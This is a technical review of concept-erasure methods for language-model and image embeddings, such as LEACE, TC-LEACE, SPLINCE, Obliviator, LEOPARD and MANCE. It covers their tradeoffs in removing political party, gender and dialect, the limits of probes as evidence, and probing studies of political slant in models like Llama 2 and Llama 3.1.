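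The shift also reveals party. Before erasure, supporters from both parties averaged 2, so the score added nothing about party once the stance was known. After erasure, Republican supporters averaged 0.4 while Democratic supporters still averaged 2, and the score separated the two groups with an AUC of about 0.87.

All of this assumes normal distributions with equal spread and an edit that changes only the offset between parties. Real erasers also change the rankings within each party. If the activation held no party information beyond stance, LEACE would delete the stance direction entirely, because the parties would differ only in that direction.

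### Erasing party within each stance

He and colleagues propose giving up the overall guarantee instead. Their task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) uses the same formula as LEACE with a different target. It finds the difference between Republican and Democratic texts among those that support the wall, does the same among those that oppose it, and removes both differences. With two stances, this removes at most two directions. Fitting TC-LEACE requires texts labeled for both stance and party, but applying it requires no labels, as with LEACE.

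After TC-LEACE, no linear probe can find party among fitting texts with the same stance. A probe can still predict party from stance, because TC-LEACE preserves the association between them by design. When β is 0.8 and the parties are the same size, knowing only whether each text supports the wall is enough to rank authors by party with an AUC of 0.90. Someone who tested the edited model with an ordinary party probe might well conclude that the erasure had failed.

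TC-LEACE doesn't fully protect stance either. If Republican and Democratic supporters differ partly along the direction that separates support from opposition, removing their difference removes some of the stance signal. TC-LEACE also doesn't prevent nonlinear probes from recovering party.

### Tests on X-rays and faces

The data in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* are images, not political text. In the main test, a hospital wants to share image embeddings (one vector per image) that help others detect a collapsed lung, without disclosing which patients have had a chest tube. The diagnosis corresponds to stance and the tube to party. Among 19,237 X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand, 88% of those with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the rest, so β is about 0.77.

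RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays, turned each image into 768 numbers. The researchers fitted the erasers on one group of patients, trained probes for the tube on a second group and tested them on a third. They trained the diagnosis probes on the first group.

| AUC on new patients | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Diagnosis, neural network probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
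| Tube, within the same diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube, within the same diagnosis, selected probe | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, across all images, selected probe | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

The "selected probe" is a linear or neural network probe, whichever did better on validation data.

LEACE lowered the linear diagnosis probe's AUC by 0.176, and 73% of that loss came from comparisons between an image with a tube and one without. The pattern resembles the invented wall example. In the usual comparison, between a collapsed lung with a tube and a normal image without one, the AUC fell from about 0.95 to about 0.61. TC-LEACE avoided about three-quarters of the total loss and leaked about as much as LEACE within each diagnosis.

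The LEACE embeddings would have passed two common checks even though they still contained information about the tube. A linear probe trained and tested on the fitting data scored exactly 0.5, as it must. Across all images, the selected probe detected the tube with an AUC of 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. But among images with the same diagnosis, its AUC was still 0.771.

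The theorem explains only a small part of that 0.771. When the researchers fitted LEACE on the same embeddings they tested, which removes most of the sampling error, linear probes within the two diagnosis groups scored 0.564 and 0.530. With TC-LEACE, the probes scored about 0.50. The conflict between the two guarantees therefore caused some leakage, but nonlinear traces and errors in estimating the averages caused more here.

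A cruder edit subtracts the average difference between images with and without a tube from every image that has one, much as the wall example subtracts 1.6 from every Republican score. This did worse than no edit. For a neural network probe on RAD-DINO embeddings, the AUC for detecting the tube among patients with the same diagnosis rose from 0.877 to 0.944. Most of the average difference was due to diagnosis, so subtracting it moved images of treated patients away from those of untreated patients with the same condition.

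The second test used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling" and "wearing earrings". The researchers chose 100 pairs of attributes in advance, and 85 had enough images in every combination. The association between paired attributes ranged from zero to 0.684, the value for smiling and high cheekbones. After LEACE erased one attribute, the selected probes could still detect it among images that matched on the other attribute. Their average AUC was 0.86 to 0.90, depending on which of four networks produced the embeddings, and between 91.5% and 97.3% of the original conditional leakage remained.

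The loss from comparisons across groups was small on average, at 0.011 to 0.014 AUC for linear probes, but it was about three times as large in the third of pairs with the strongest associations. The formula behind the wall example, applied to measurements taken before erasure, predicted this loss to within about 0.003 on average. TC-LEACE removed roughly two-thirds of the loss for strongly associated pairs and did slightly worse than LEACE for weakly associated ones. Over all 85 pairs, its advantage over LEACE was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

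Only the theorem applies directly to politics. It holds for any vectors with two yes-or-no labels, whether from X-rays or tweets. The effect sizes don't transfer because they depend on how a network arranges its features. The realistic case also uses just one pair of labels, with only about 34 images per test group showing a tube but no collapsed lung.

It is also unclear which diagnosis row a language model would resemble. The neural network probe lost only 0.021 because the diagnosis was still encoded nonlinearly. A language model's later layers are also nonlinear, but unlike the probe, they weren't trained on edited activations.

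Research on political text has mostly erased attributes that nobody wanted to keep. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) used LEACE to remove the source from embeddings of congressional bills, executive orders and newspaper articles. The texts then clustered better by topic with all ten embedding models. But their derivation assumes that source and content are uncorrelated, and they warn that the edit may distort content otherwise. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) report that LEACE lowered a linear probe's AUC for the source of bills and senators' tweets from 1.00 to 0.61. They say they did not investigate correlation between the erased attribute and the content, which is the main difficulty in erasing party.

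### Preserving stance while erasing party

SPLINCE keeps LEACE's overall guarantee and also requires the covariance between activation and stance to stay exactly the same. Among all edits that meet both conditions, it uses the one that changes activations least. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that such an edit exists as long as the activation's covariances with party and with stance don't point along the same line.

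SPLINCE does not get around the theorem. It preserves the covariance with stance, which keeps μ₁ − μ₀ at its original size, so the last term of the equation stays and party must remain detectable within at least one stance. Holstege and colleagues also prove that if a linear classifier is retrained on the edited activations without a penalty on large weights, it makes the same predictions after SPLINCE as after LEACE. On the X-rays, the results of retrained linear probes never differed by more than 0.009 between the two erasers.

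SPLINCE can still help when nobody retrains the parts of the model after the edit, as is usual with language models. Holstege and colleagues edited the last layer of several Llama models and tested them on prompts such as "the plumber wanted that", where the next word might be "he" or "she". They wanted to remove the influence of stereotypes (plumbers are men) and keep the influence of facts (a waitress is a woman). In Llama 3 8B, a one-point rise in a profession's stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.98. This factor was 0.88 after LEACE and 0.82 after SPLINCE, where 1 means no influence. The factor for the factual score fell from 19.02 to 7.68 with LEACE, but only to 13.43 with SPLINCE.

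In some of these results, SPLINCE changed what it was meant to preserve. In Llama 2 7B, it raised the factual factor from 15.71 to 24.27. The constraint fixes a covariance but does not control how the model uses it. Holstege and colleagues also say the method sometimes fails in middle layers, where people usually edit a political direction.

Another option is to separate the concepts before erasing one of them. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* reports that this raised accuracy for the worst-served group by about 22 points on average, while leakage stayed similar. Separating the concepts reduces accidental damage, but it can't remove an association that exists in the texts.

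### Someone has to choose what counts as bias

TC-LEACE and SPLINCE both need a label for each concept the edit should preserve. *MANCE* points out that these concepts are usually unknown, so the constraint is hard to specify. In politics, people can name many concepts that might qualify, but they won't agree on which ones to preserve.

An essay might argue against abortion from Catholic teaching. Someone who thinks of bias as partisan tone would keep the religion and the stance, and erase only what still distinguishes Republicans from Democrats who make the same argument. Someone else may worry that the model infers the writer's party from the religion and adjusts its answers. They would also want religion to stop predicting party, and would have to accept damage to the model's representation of religion. Either edit can come with a proof. The association β determines how much the two aims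 conflict, but not which one is right.

Sparing everything the model must keep isn't practical either. An edit that conditions on two stances, ten topics and four regions has to estimate a party difference in 80 groups of texts, and each group needs enough authors from both parties. Some groups will have no authors from one party. For example, no Democrat in Congress voted for the 2025 tax law, so congressional Democrats' texts about it offer little or no basis for comparing its Democratic and Republican supporters.

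A researcher could instead rebalance the fitting texts so that each party supports the wall equally often. That makes β zero in the sample, but the association returns in ordinary text, and the researcher still has to choose to balance stance and not, say, religion or vocabulary. Vocabulary may be the hardest case, because "illegal alien" and "undocumented immigrant" differ by party, by stance and in what they imply about the person. Whoever labels the data has to decide which of those differences the model should keep.

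## What probes recover after gender and race are erased

Gender and race are convenient for testing erasure because both have large labelled text datasets and few people want a model to use either when sorting job applicants. Researchers erase the attribute from stored activations, train a new probe on the edited activations, and compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the larger group. After linear erasure, a nonlinear probe still beats that baseline by a wide margin in most language models. Newer methods that target nonlinear probes bring the margin close to zero, but they usually lose some other information, and the test can overstate how thoroughly they erase the attribute.

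### Early tests, 2018 to 2020

In 2018, a common way to remove an attribute was adversarial training, in which two networks learn together. An encoder turns text into a vector for some task, and an adversary tries to predict a demographic attribute of the text's author from that vector. Training rewards the encoder when the adversary fails. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found that the adversary ended up at chance, but a new classifier trained on the same encoded sentences did substantially better. The encoder had learned to defeat only the adversary it was trained against. The same thing happened across several tasks, datasets and demographic attributes.

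A year later, in *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested word embeddings debiased with the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, which removes the gender direction. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embedding and had an algorithm sort their edited vectors into two clusters without labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the edit. "Nurse" no longer had a gender projection, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

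*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced INLP, a method that deletes one probe direction after another, and tested it on word vectors. Before the deletions, a linear classifier could tell male-biased from female-biased words perfectly. Afterwards, its accuracy fell to 49.3%, no better than chance, but a neural network with one hidden layer reached 85.0%.

### Thirteen language models after linear erasure

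*MANCE* (July 2026) has the fullest benchmark so far. It uses middle-layer activations from 13 language models in the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The three concepts to erase are gender (in short biographies), the safety of a chatbot's response, and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Each of the 39 combinations of model and concept has 12,000 examples, with 7,200 used to fit the eraser and 2,400 to test it.

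Each concept has a second label that the eraser should not affect. For gender it is the person's profession, for safety it is how helpful the response is, and for sycophancy it is which answer is preferred. Under the strictest limit, accuracy on this label may fall by at most one percentage point.

Within that limit, a new nonlinear probe beat the majority guess by an average of 18.3 points after LEACE and 14.1 points after INLP. Raising the limit to ten points hardly changed these margins (18.6 and 13.6), so the limit wasn't what kept the linear methods from erasing more.

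The averages hide large differences between concepts. The table shows the accuracy of a new nonlinear probe, averaged over the 13 models.

| Concept | Majority guess | After LEACE | After LEACE and a covariance step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |

The covariance step deals with groups that have the same average but a different spread. It computes how each group's activations vary, finds the two directions in which that variation differs most between groups, and deletes them. After this step, the probe could recover almost nothing about sycophancy, so it had probably been relying on differences in spread. The step removed only about a quarter of the remaining leakage for gender and about half for safety.

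Linear methods vary in how well they remove sycophancy, though *MANCE* describes it as already solved by them. In Llama 3.2 3B, a nonlinear probe for sycophancy was still 34.5 points above the majority guess after LEACE but only 0.3 points above it after INLP. INLP deletes many directions, and here it evidently deleted those with unequal spread as well. It helped much less with gender, where the probe in the same model was 35.0 points above the majority guess after LEACE and 31.7 after INLP.

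A linear edit can therefore stop nonlinear probes from recovering some concepts, if it deletes enough of the right directions. Nobody can tell in advance whether political party is one of them. Gender in biographies seems the closer comparison, since, like party, it shows up in many small ways and correlates with content the model needs.

### Measuring differences beyond the average

An eraser can stop every possible probe only if it gives both groups the same distribution of activations, not just the same average, so it needs a way to measure how far apart two distributions are. Three recent erasers use a kernel, a formula for how similar two activations are. The Gaussian kernel gives 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

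The four invented texts about guns and abortion, which LEACE left unchanged, show why this helps. The left-leaning texts were at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the right-leaning texts were at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Let the similarity of two texts be exp(−d²/4), where d is the distance between them.

- Two texts at the same point have a similarity of 1.
- Two texts from the same party at different points have d² = 8 and a similarity of about 0.14.
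- Two texts from different parties have d² = 4 and a similarity of about 0.37.

Randomly drawn pairs have an average similarity of 0.57 within a party and 0.37 between parties. These would be equal if party made no difference, so the gap of 0.20 shows a difference that the averages did not show.

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, turns this comparison into a single number:

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²

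Here n is the number of texts, K is the table of similarities between their activations, L is the table of similarities between their labels (1 for the same label and 0 otherwise), and H is a matrix that subtracts averages. With two groups of equal size, HSIC is a quarter of the gap, or 0.05 in this example. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the activation and the label are statistically independent, in which case no probe can recover the label from the activation. With limited data, HSIC is an estimate and may miss small or intricate differences.

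### Four ways to erase nonlinear traces

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, build an eraser around HSIC. Obliviator works in rounds:

1. Train a small neural network that transforms the activations. Its loss goes up with the HSIC between the output and gender. It goes down with the HSIC between the output and whatever should survive, namely the original activation, the previous round's version and, if available, the profession labels.
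2. Look for functions of the output that have zero covariance with gender and correlate as strongly as possible with what should survive. Use their values as the new activation.
3. Start again from the new activation, and continue until probes for gender do about as well as the majority guess.

The rounds matter because erasing gender competes with preserving profession. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single network to do both at once, accuracy fell on both gender and profession, then levelled off before gender was fully erased.

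*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) presents a simpler method, LEOPARD, which finds a projection that keeps a chosen number of dimensions and deletes the rest. The better version first applies a form of LEACE, then adjusts the projection step by step to reduce the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups. When the groups are equally large, the square of this measure is twice the similarity gap. The approach is called density matching because the goal is to make the groups' whole distributions match.

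The finished edit is a single matrix multiplication, but it can stop nonlinear probes because no probe can use a dimension that has been removed. This requires removing many dimensions. LEOPARD kept between 50 and 150 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations when it brought probes' accuracy on gender close to that of always guessing the majority class.

The eraser in *MANCE* rests on the idea that real activations fill only a small, curved part of the space, and that an edit does less damage if it stays there. It repeats the following steps 60 times:

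1. Train a neural network probe for the concept on the current activations. To save time, this happens only every eighth round.
2. For each activation, find the most similar unedited activations and work out in which directions they vary.
3. Compute the probe's gradient, the direction in which its prediction changes fastest, and keep only the part that lies along those directions of natural variation.
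4. Remove some of the activation's component along the result, moving it by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.

The full version, MANCE++, applies LEACE and the covariance step first. Within the one-point limit, it left the probe 1.6 points above the majority guess on average, but it met the limit in only 33 of the 39 cases. To test whether staying near natural activations matters, the researchers ran the same procedure without that restriction, using steps of about the same size. Leakage stayed at 6 to 10 points, and fewer cases met the limit.

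The fourth method is the encoder and decoder from *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (October 2026), which together form an autoencoder. With z for the encoder's output, a code of 512 numbers, and c for the person's gender, training minimizes

reconstruction error + λ × HSIC(z, c)

The decoder receives gender directly, so the code needs to carry only the remaining information. The HSIC term penalizes any gender information left in the code, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. With λ at 0.1 to 0.5, a probe on BERT's edited activations still predicted profession with about 76–77% accuracy. With λ at 5, that accuracy fell to 72.3%, and a gender probe's accuracy was within a percentage point of always guessing the majority gender.

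The method's guarantee requires an independent code, perfect reconstruction, and text in which gender is unrelated to everything else. To test what happens when the last assumption fails, the researchers generated synthetic data in which the concept depended increasingly on one of three hidden numbers. Erasure still worked, but that number became harder to recover from the code, while the other two stayed intact. This is the desired pattern, but if the erased concept were party, the number that became harder to recover would be a person's position on the issues.

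### The cost in accuracy

Researchers usually use Bias in Bios to measure how much other information is lost when gender is erased. It contains about 400,000 biographies from the web, each labelled by profession (28 in all) and gender (male or female). The table gives results for BERT. Always guessing "male" is right about 54% of the time, and always guessing "professor" is right about 30% of the time.

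| Eraser | Accuracy of gender probe | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |

The LEOPARD figures are from Saillenfest and Lemberger, and the Obliviator and autoencoder figures are from *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, so small differences between LEOPARD and the other two methods mean little. The autoencoder's lead over Obliviator is too large to dismiss, but its developers ran the comparison. For every method, they trained five versions and reported the one with the best balance of erasure and accuracy.

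The loss of accuracy on profession also depends on the model. Akbari and colleagues report that Obliviator caused only a small loss on activations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model when they gave it the profession labels. They suggest that the loss reflects what a particular model has learned to associate, not necessarily a real-world link. In the autoencoder comparison, Obliviator did worse on the same model. With gender accuracy at about 57%, profession accuracy fell from 85% to 50–70% after Obliviator, compared with 76% after the autoencoder.

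MANCE++ appears to do the least damage to the profession probe. With the limit set at five points, it reduced the gender probe to guessing the majority class and lost only 1.4 points on profession, averaged over the 13 models. But the benchmark reports whichever of a method's edits scores best on the test data. This favours methods with many rounds over LEACE, which produces only one edit, because the more edits there are to choose from, the more likely one is to look good by luck.

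For race, the usual data are tweets labeled by whether they are closer to African-American English or Standard American English, so dialect stands in for race. LEOPARD reduced a probe's accuracy on this label from 88.0% to 57.2%, where guessing gives 50%, but accuracy on whether the tweet was happy or sad also fell, from 75.8% to 70.2%. Two older nonlinear methods did better on both measures, with 53.7% and 73.9%. Saillenfest and Lemberger see this as a limit of projection, because LEOPARD had to delete a great many dimensions to reach these results.

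Erasing dialect from representations of tweets also lowers accuracy on sentiment more when the two are correlated. Akbari and colleagues varied the mix of dialects among happy and sad tweets, and ran Obliviator until a probe's accuracy on dialect fell to 55%. With an even mix, accuracy on sentiment fell only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, it fell from 72.4% to 57.8%. They attribute the larger drop to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of how dialect and text are related.

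A more basic reason, which also matters for politics, is that if an activation is fully independent of party, any classifier that uses it must label the same share of Republican and Democratic texts as supporting the border wall. In the earlier example, the true shares were 90% and 10%, so the classifier's error rates for the two parties add up to at least 80%, whatever share it labels as supportive. If both parties write equally often, it can be right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

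The same calculation gives a much higher ceiling for biographies, because men and women differ much less in their professions than Republicans and Democrats do on the wall. Based on the professions that Saillenfest and Lemberger's classifier predicted before erasure, the ceiling on accuracy is about 87%. BERT's accuracy started at 80%, so completely erasing gender needn't lower it. A good result on biographies therefore doesn't suggest that party could be erased with little loss of accuracy.

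### Whether Obliviator erases everything

Akbari and colleagues report that Obliviator achieves full erasure on all their datasets. They tested each edited representation with three neural networks and seven support vector machines, which are classifiers that can draw very intricate boundaries, and took the highest of the ten scores. With the best of the older erasure methods, that score was still 8 to 14 points above what always guessing the majority class would achieve.

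The benchmark in *MANCE* gives less favourable results, particularly for images. The paper erased 40 attributes one at a time from representations of celebrity photographs, and measured the damage to the five other attributes most correlated with each. Obliviator exceeded the one-point limit for 38 of the 40 erased attributes, and MANCE++ exceeded it for 21. When the paper measured damage to the five least correlated attributes instead, Obliviator exceeded the limit for 25.

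Two of the paper's tables contradict each other on the text results. In one, Obliviator stays within the one-point limit in only 13 of the 39 cases, with no leakage in any of them. In the other, it stays within the limit in all 39, with average leakage of 4.3 points. The text results therefore don't show how often Obliviator does too much damage.

The results disagree partly because they use different definitions of success. Akbari and colleagues continue until the attribute is gone and then report the loss in performance, while the benchmark limits that loss and reports how much of the attribute remains. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because even with a limit of five points, Obliviator didn't reduce probe accuracy on gender to that of always guessing the majority class in any of the 13 language models. The amount of data may also contribute, since the benchmark fitted each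 eraser on 7,200 examples, far fewer than the full collection of biographies contains, and HSIC is harder to estimate from a small sample.

Akbari and colleagues' own figures give further reason to doubt that the erasure was complete. They trained classifiers to predict profession from the edited activations, and compared how often the classifiers assigned men and women to each profession. If the activations were independent of gender, these rates would differ only by sampling error. For BERT, the average difference per profession fell only from 0.0204 to 0.0147. Over 28 professions, 0.0147 adds up to 0.41, so with equal numbers of men and women, someone who saw only the predicted profession could guess the person's gender correctly about 60% of the time. Unless this difference was measured before the erasure finished, some information about gender remained. On one of the tweet datasets,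 the corresponding difference fell from 0.219 to 0.006, which fits the claim of complete erasure much better.

### A failed probe is weak evidence

If a new probe predicts gender well on texts it has not seen, the activations contain information about gender. But a probe's failure doesn't show that the information is gone, because the probe may be the wrong kind or may have had too little data or training.

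When Akbari and colleagues tested a simpler, one-step version of their eraser, their neural network probes missed information that was still there. The probes did no better than chance, but a support vector machine was correct about 80% of the time. After the researchers reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the neural networks, the networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The information had been in a form that the networks had trouble learning from.

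Something similar seems to have happened in the *MANCE* benchmark. In Gemma 3 12B, the gender probe was right 53.9% of the time after LEACE, exactly the share of the larger group. After the researchers added the covariance step, a new probe was right 60.6% of the time. That step only deletes directions, so it can't have added information about gender, and the first probe must have missed some that was already there. A score equal to the majority share is ambiguous anyway, because a probe that has learned nothing can get it by giving the same answer for every text.

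This matters for the benchmark's best results, which come from MANCE, a method that trains neural networks to find the concept and edits the activations until those networks fail. The benchmark then tests the edited activations with a smaller neural network. Elazar and Goldberg warned that information can survive an eraser trained to defeat one kind of classifier, and testing with a newly trained network of a similar kind only partly addresses their concern. The paper describes its results as measurements with one fixed type of probe, not guarantees.

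Testing several kinds of probe helps because a single probe can underestimate how much information remains. After the autoencoder had erased dialect from one set of tweets, a neural network predicted dialect with 52.9% accuracy, where guessing gives 50.1%. A support vector machine reached 56.0%. The best score, 57.3%, came from a much simpler method that copies the label of the most similar tweets. Using only the neural network would have put the leakage at under 3 percentage points when it was at least 7.

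The autoencoder paper also tests for independence without training a probe. It computes HSIC on new tweets, shuffles the labels 500 times, and checks whether the real value stands out from the shuffled ones. The test is repeated on 20 separate samples, of which about one would show a link by chance even if none existed.

| Tweets per sample | Unedited BERT | Autoencoder, first dataset | Autoencoder, second dataset |
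|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The erasure looks perfect with 1,000 tweets but is clearly incomplete with 5,000. Little information remains, since HSIC fell by a factor of at least 67 on both datasets. That reduction could well be enough to keep a hiring tool from relying on dialect, even though it doesn't remove all the information.

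The way a probe is scored also affects which eraser looks best. Besides accuracy, Saillenfest and Lemberger measured description length, which is higher when the attribute is harder to learn from the activations. On biographies, gender probes were right 54.1% of the time after LEOPARD and 58.8% after FaRM, an older method, so LEOPARD appears more thorough. But the description length was 193.5 for LEOPARD and 236.9 for FaRM, which suggests that FaRM is more thorough.

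Akbari and colleagues propose a stricter check, which tests whether a large network can even memorise the attribute for its training texts. It can't if men's and women's activations overlap enough. After erasure with Obliviator, the training accuracy of a network with five hidden layers fell to near chance. This is better evidence than a low score on new texts, because a weak probe is a less likely explanation. The result still depends on the network, since a large enough one can memorise almost anything.

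### Few of these edits have gone back into a model

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers run each text through a model once, save one vector per text, edit the saved vectors and train probes on them. The model never continues its computation from the edited vectors, so the results don't show how erasure would change its writing.

Some of the erasers would be hard to use between the layers of a running model. Obliviator can return a vector with a different number of entries from the original, which the next layer couldn't take as input. MANCE keeps the size the same, but it has to search a store of unedited activations for every new one it edits. LEOPARD needs only one matrix, so it would be easy to insert, but a model that loses most of its dimensions at some layer may not produce much useful text afterwards.

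The autoencoder paper is the exception. It trained an autoencoder on activations from the last layer of Qwen2.5 7B, with toxicity as the concept, and replaced each activation with the decoder's non-toxic version as the model wrote. The text became incoherent, and its perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the unedited model, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Encoding and decoding the activations without changing the toxicity did similar damage, so the cause was small reconstruction errors in each activation, which accumulated from word to word. An autoencoder with a code four times as large reduced perplexity to 10.9.

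Adding the difference between the decoder's non-toxic and toxic versions to the original activation produced much better text than the version that erased the concept. The toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.074, and perplexity rose only to 3.81. But this method steers the model without erasing the concept, because it keeps the original activation.

An experiment with gender in Llama 2 7B separates the two effects even more clearly. The researchers gave the model biographies and edited its last activation towards the opposite gender. They then checked whether the model favoured words of the new gender, such as "she" instead of "he", and whether a new probe could still find the original gender.

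| Edit | Model favours the new gender | Probe finds the original gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 78.1% |
| Adding a fixed direction | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| Autoencoder, replacing the activation | 99.2% | 63.3% |

Adding a fixed direction changed the model's choice of words in more than 90% of cases, and it made the original gender easier to detect. The edit pushes men's biographies one way and women's the other, so the direction of the push indicates the original gender.

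## What probes find when they look for political slant

Linear probes can rank members of Congress by their voting records from little more than their names, and they can usually tell a Republican's tweet from a Democrat's. It is less clear exactly what these probes detect, or whether it all lies along one direction, and both questions matter for removing political slant.

### Predicting votes from a name

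Kim and colleagues tested three 7-billion-parameter chat models: Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna (a fine-tuned version of Llama 2). They asked each model for a statement by a named politician and supplied the opening words of the reply ("In 2019, [name] said that"). At that point, before the model had written any of the statement, they recorded the small vector that each attention head produced. They trained a separate probe on each of a model's 1,024 heads.

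The label was DW-NOMINATE, a score from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) based on roll-call votes. Legislators who tend to vote together get similar scores. Kim and colleagues trained the probes on half of the 552 politicians, tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. They measured success with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

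| Spearman correlation | Llama 2 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best head, linear probe | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Best head, nonlinear probe | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
| Average of the 32 best heads, linear probes | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| Best head, shuffled labels | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.156 |
| News outlets, 32 best heads, no retraining | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |

Most of the attention heads that predicted slant well were in the middle layers. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones, which Kim and colleagues take as evidence that slant is represented linearly. Linear erasure might still leave some of it behind, since gender in word vectors was also perfectly readable by a linear classifier and survived linear erasure.

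Party alone could account for most of the 0.85 correlation, although a figure that high suggests that the probes make fine distinctions between politicians. Democrats and Republicans in Congress barely overlap in their DW-NOMINATE scores. Suppose they don't overlap at all and the parties are equally large. A probe that gives every Democrat one score and every Republican a higher one then gets a correlation of 0.87. A probe that separates the parties perfectly but orders the members of each party at random gets 0.75. Raising that to 0.85 takes a correlation of only about 0.4 within each party. The probes probably detect more than party, but not much more.

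The politician's name also matters more than the request for a political statement. In *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Nourji (2026) repeated the experiment with a prompt that asked the model to write each politician's name backwards. The best heads still reached 0.771 in Llama 2 (compared with 0.854 for the original prompt), 0.682 in Llama 3.1 8B (compared with 0.881) and 0.692 in Qwen 2.5 7B (compared with 0.833). Much of what the probes detect therefore comes from the model's associations with a particular person, which are present even when the task is unrelated to politics.

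The results for news outlets are better evidence that the probes detect something more general than voting scores. Kim and colleagues took the probes they had trained on politicians and applied them unchanged to prompts naming 400 outlets, such as Fox News. The predictions had correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, whose politically balanced groups of analysts score articles. Outlets have no voting scores for the model to have memorised, but the probes could still be picking up the outlets' reputations, which the model would have learned from the same kind of text as politicians' reputations.

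### Telling the parties' tweets apart

Tam gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the text of each of the 190,491 congressional tweets without the author's name. At every layer, Tam trained a logistic regression to predict the author's party from the activation at the tweet's last token.

| Layers | AUC on held-out tweets |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.53–0.70 |
| 5–13 | 0.67–0.89 |
| 14 onwards | 0.92–0.945 |

Probes can easily identify party from about halfway through the model onwards. From layer 14 onwards, the five rounds of cross-validation also produced similar directions, with cosine similarities of around 0.90 or more. Some of that similarity arises because any two rounds share three-quarters of their training data.

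Tam chose layer 18 for closer study. Scoring all the tweets by their projection onto the probe's direction gave an AUC of 0.945. Cross-validation, which is less likely to overstate performance, gave 0.935.

The probe may have learned about particular authors as well as parties. Members of Congress tweet often and repeat themselves, naming their states, promoting their own bills and reusing hashtags. If one member's tweets are in both the training and the test data, a probe can use these habits to identify the party without having learned anything about Republicans or Democrats in general. Testing only on members whose tweets were not in the training data would rule this out.

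### What the gap between 0.945 and 0.715 means

Tam also tried a simpler direction at layer 18, the average Republican activation minus the average Democratic one, but its AUC was only 0.715. Tam takes the lower score as a sign that the partisan representation has several dimensions, which a single axis between the averages can't capture.

That may be true, but the gap doesn't show it. In the earlier formality example, the parties differed in only one way, and the probe still beat the mean difference, with an AUC of 0.88 against 0.76, because it cancelled out variation that both parties shared. If the parties are 0.8 apart instead of 1, and the correlation between the two entries is 0.935 instead of 0.8, the AUCs become 0.94 and 0.71, almost exactly Tam's figures. LEACE could still remove the one difference between the parties, and no probe of any kind could find party afterwards. An activation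 with 4,096 entries gives a probe far more shared variation to cancel, including topic, length and tone.

Comparing the two parties' averages can reveal only one dimension of partisanship, because two points always differ along a single line. If there are more dimensions, the difference between the parties might point in different directions for different topics, or there might be traces that only a nonlinear probe can use. Researchers could compute the party difference separately for tweets about taxes, guns and immigration and measure the angles between the results. They could also erase the overall difference and train new probes on what remains.

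The gap matters for removal because Tam's partisan direction is the probe's weight vector, not the mean difference. In the adjusted example, a new linear probe still gets an AUC of 0.61 after the weight vector is removed.

### Breaking the direction into features

Tam has better evidence for several dimensions from a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as the sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. It works in three steps:

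1. An encoder turns the activation into 32,768 numbers, one for each entry in the dictionary. These entries are called features.
2. The network keeps the 64 largest numbers and sets the rest to zero.
3. A decoder multiplies each remaining number by its feature's vector and adds up the results.

Training adjusts the network to bring the sum as close as possible to the original activation, without using any party labels. Because so few features can be active at once, many of them respond to something a person can recognise, which researchers can identify by reading the texts that activate the feature most strongly. In Tam's earlier attempts, which penalised activity but did not limit it to 64 features, more than 27,000 features were active for the average tweet.

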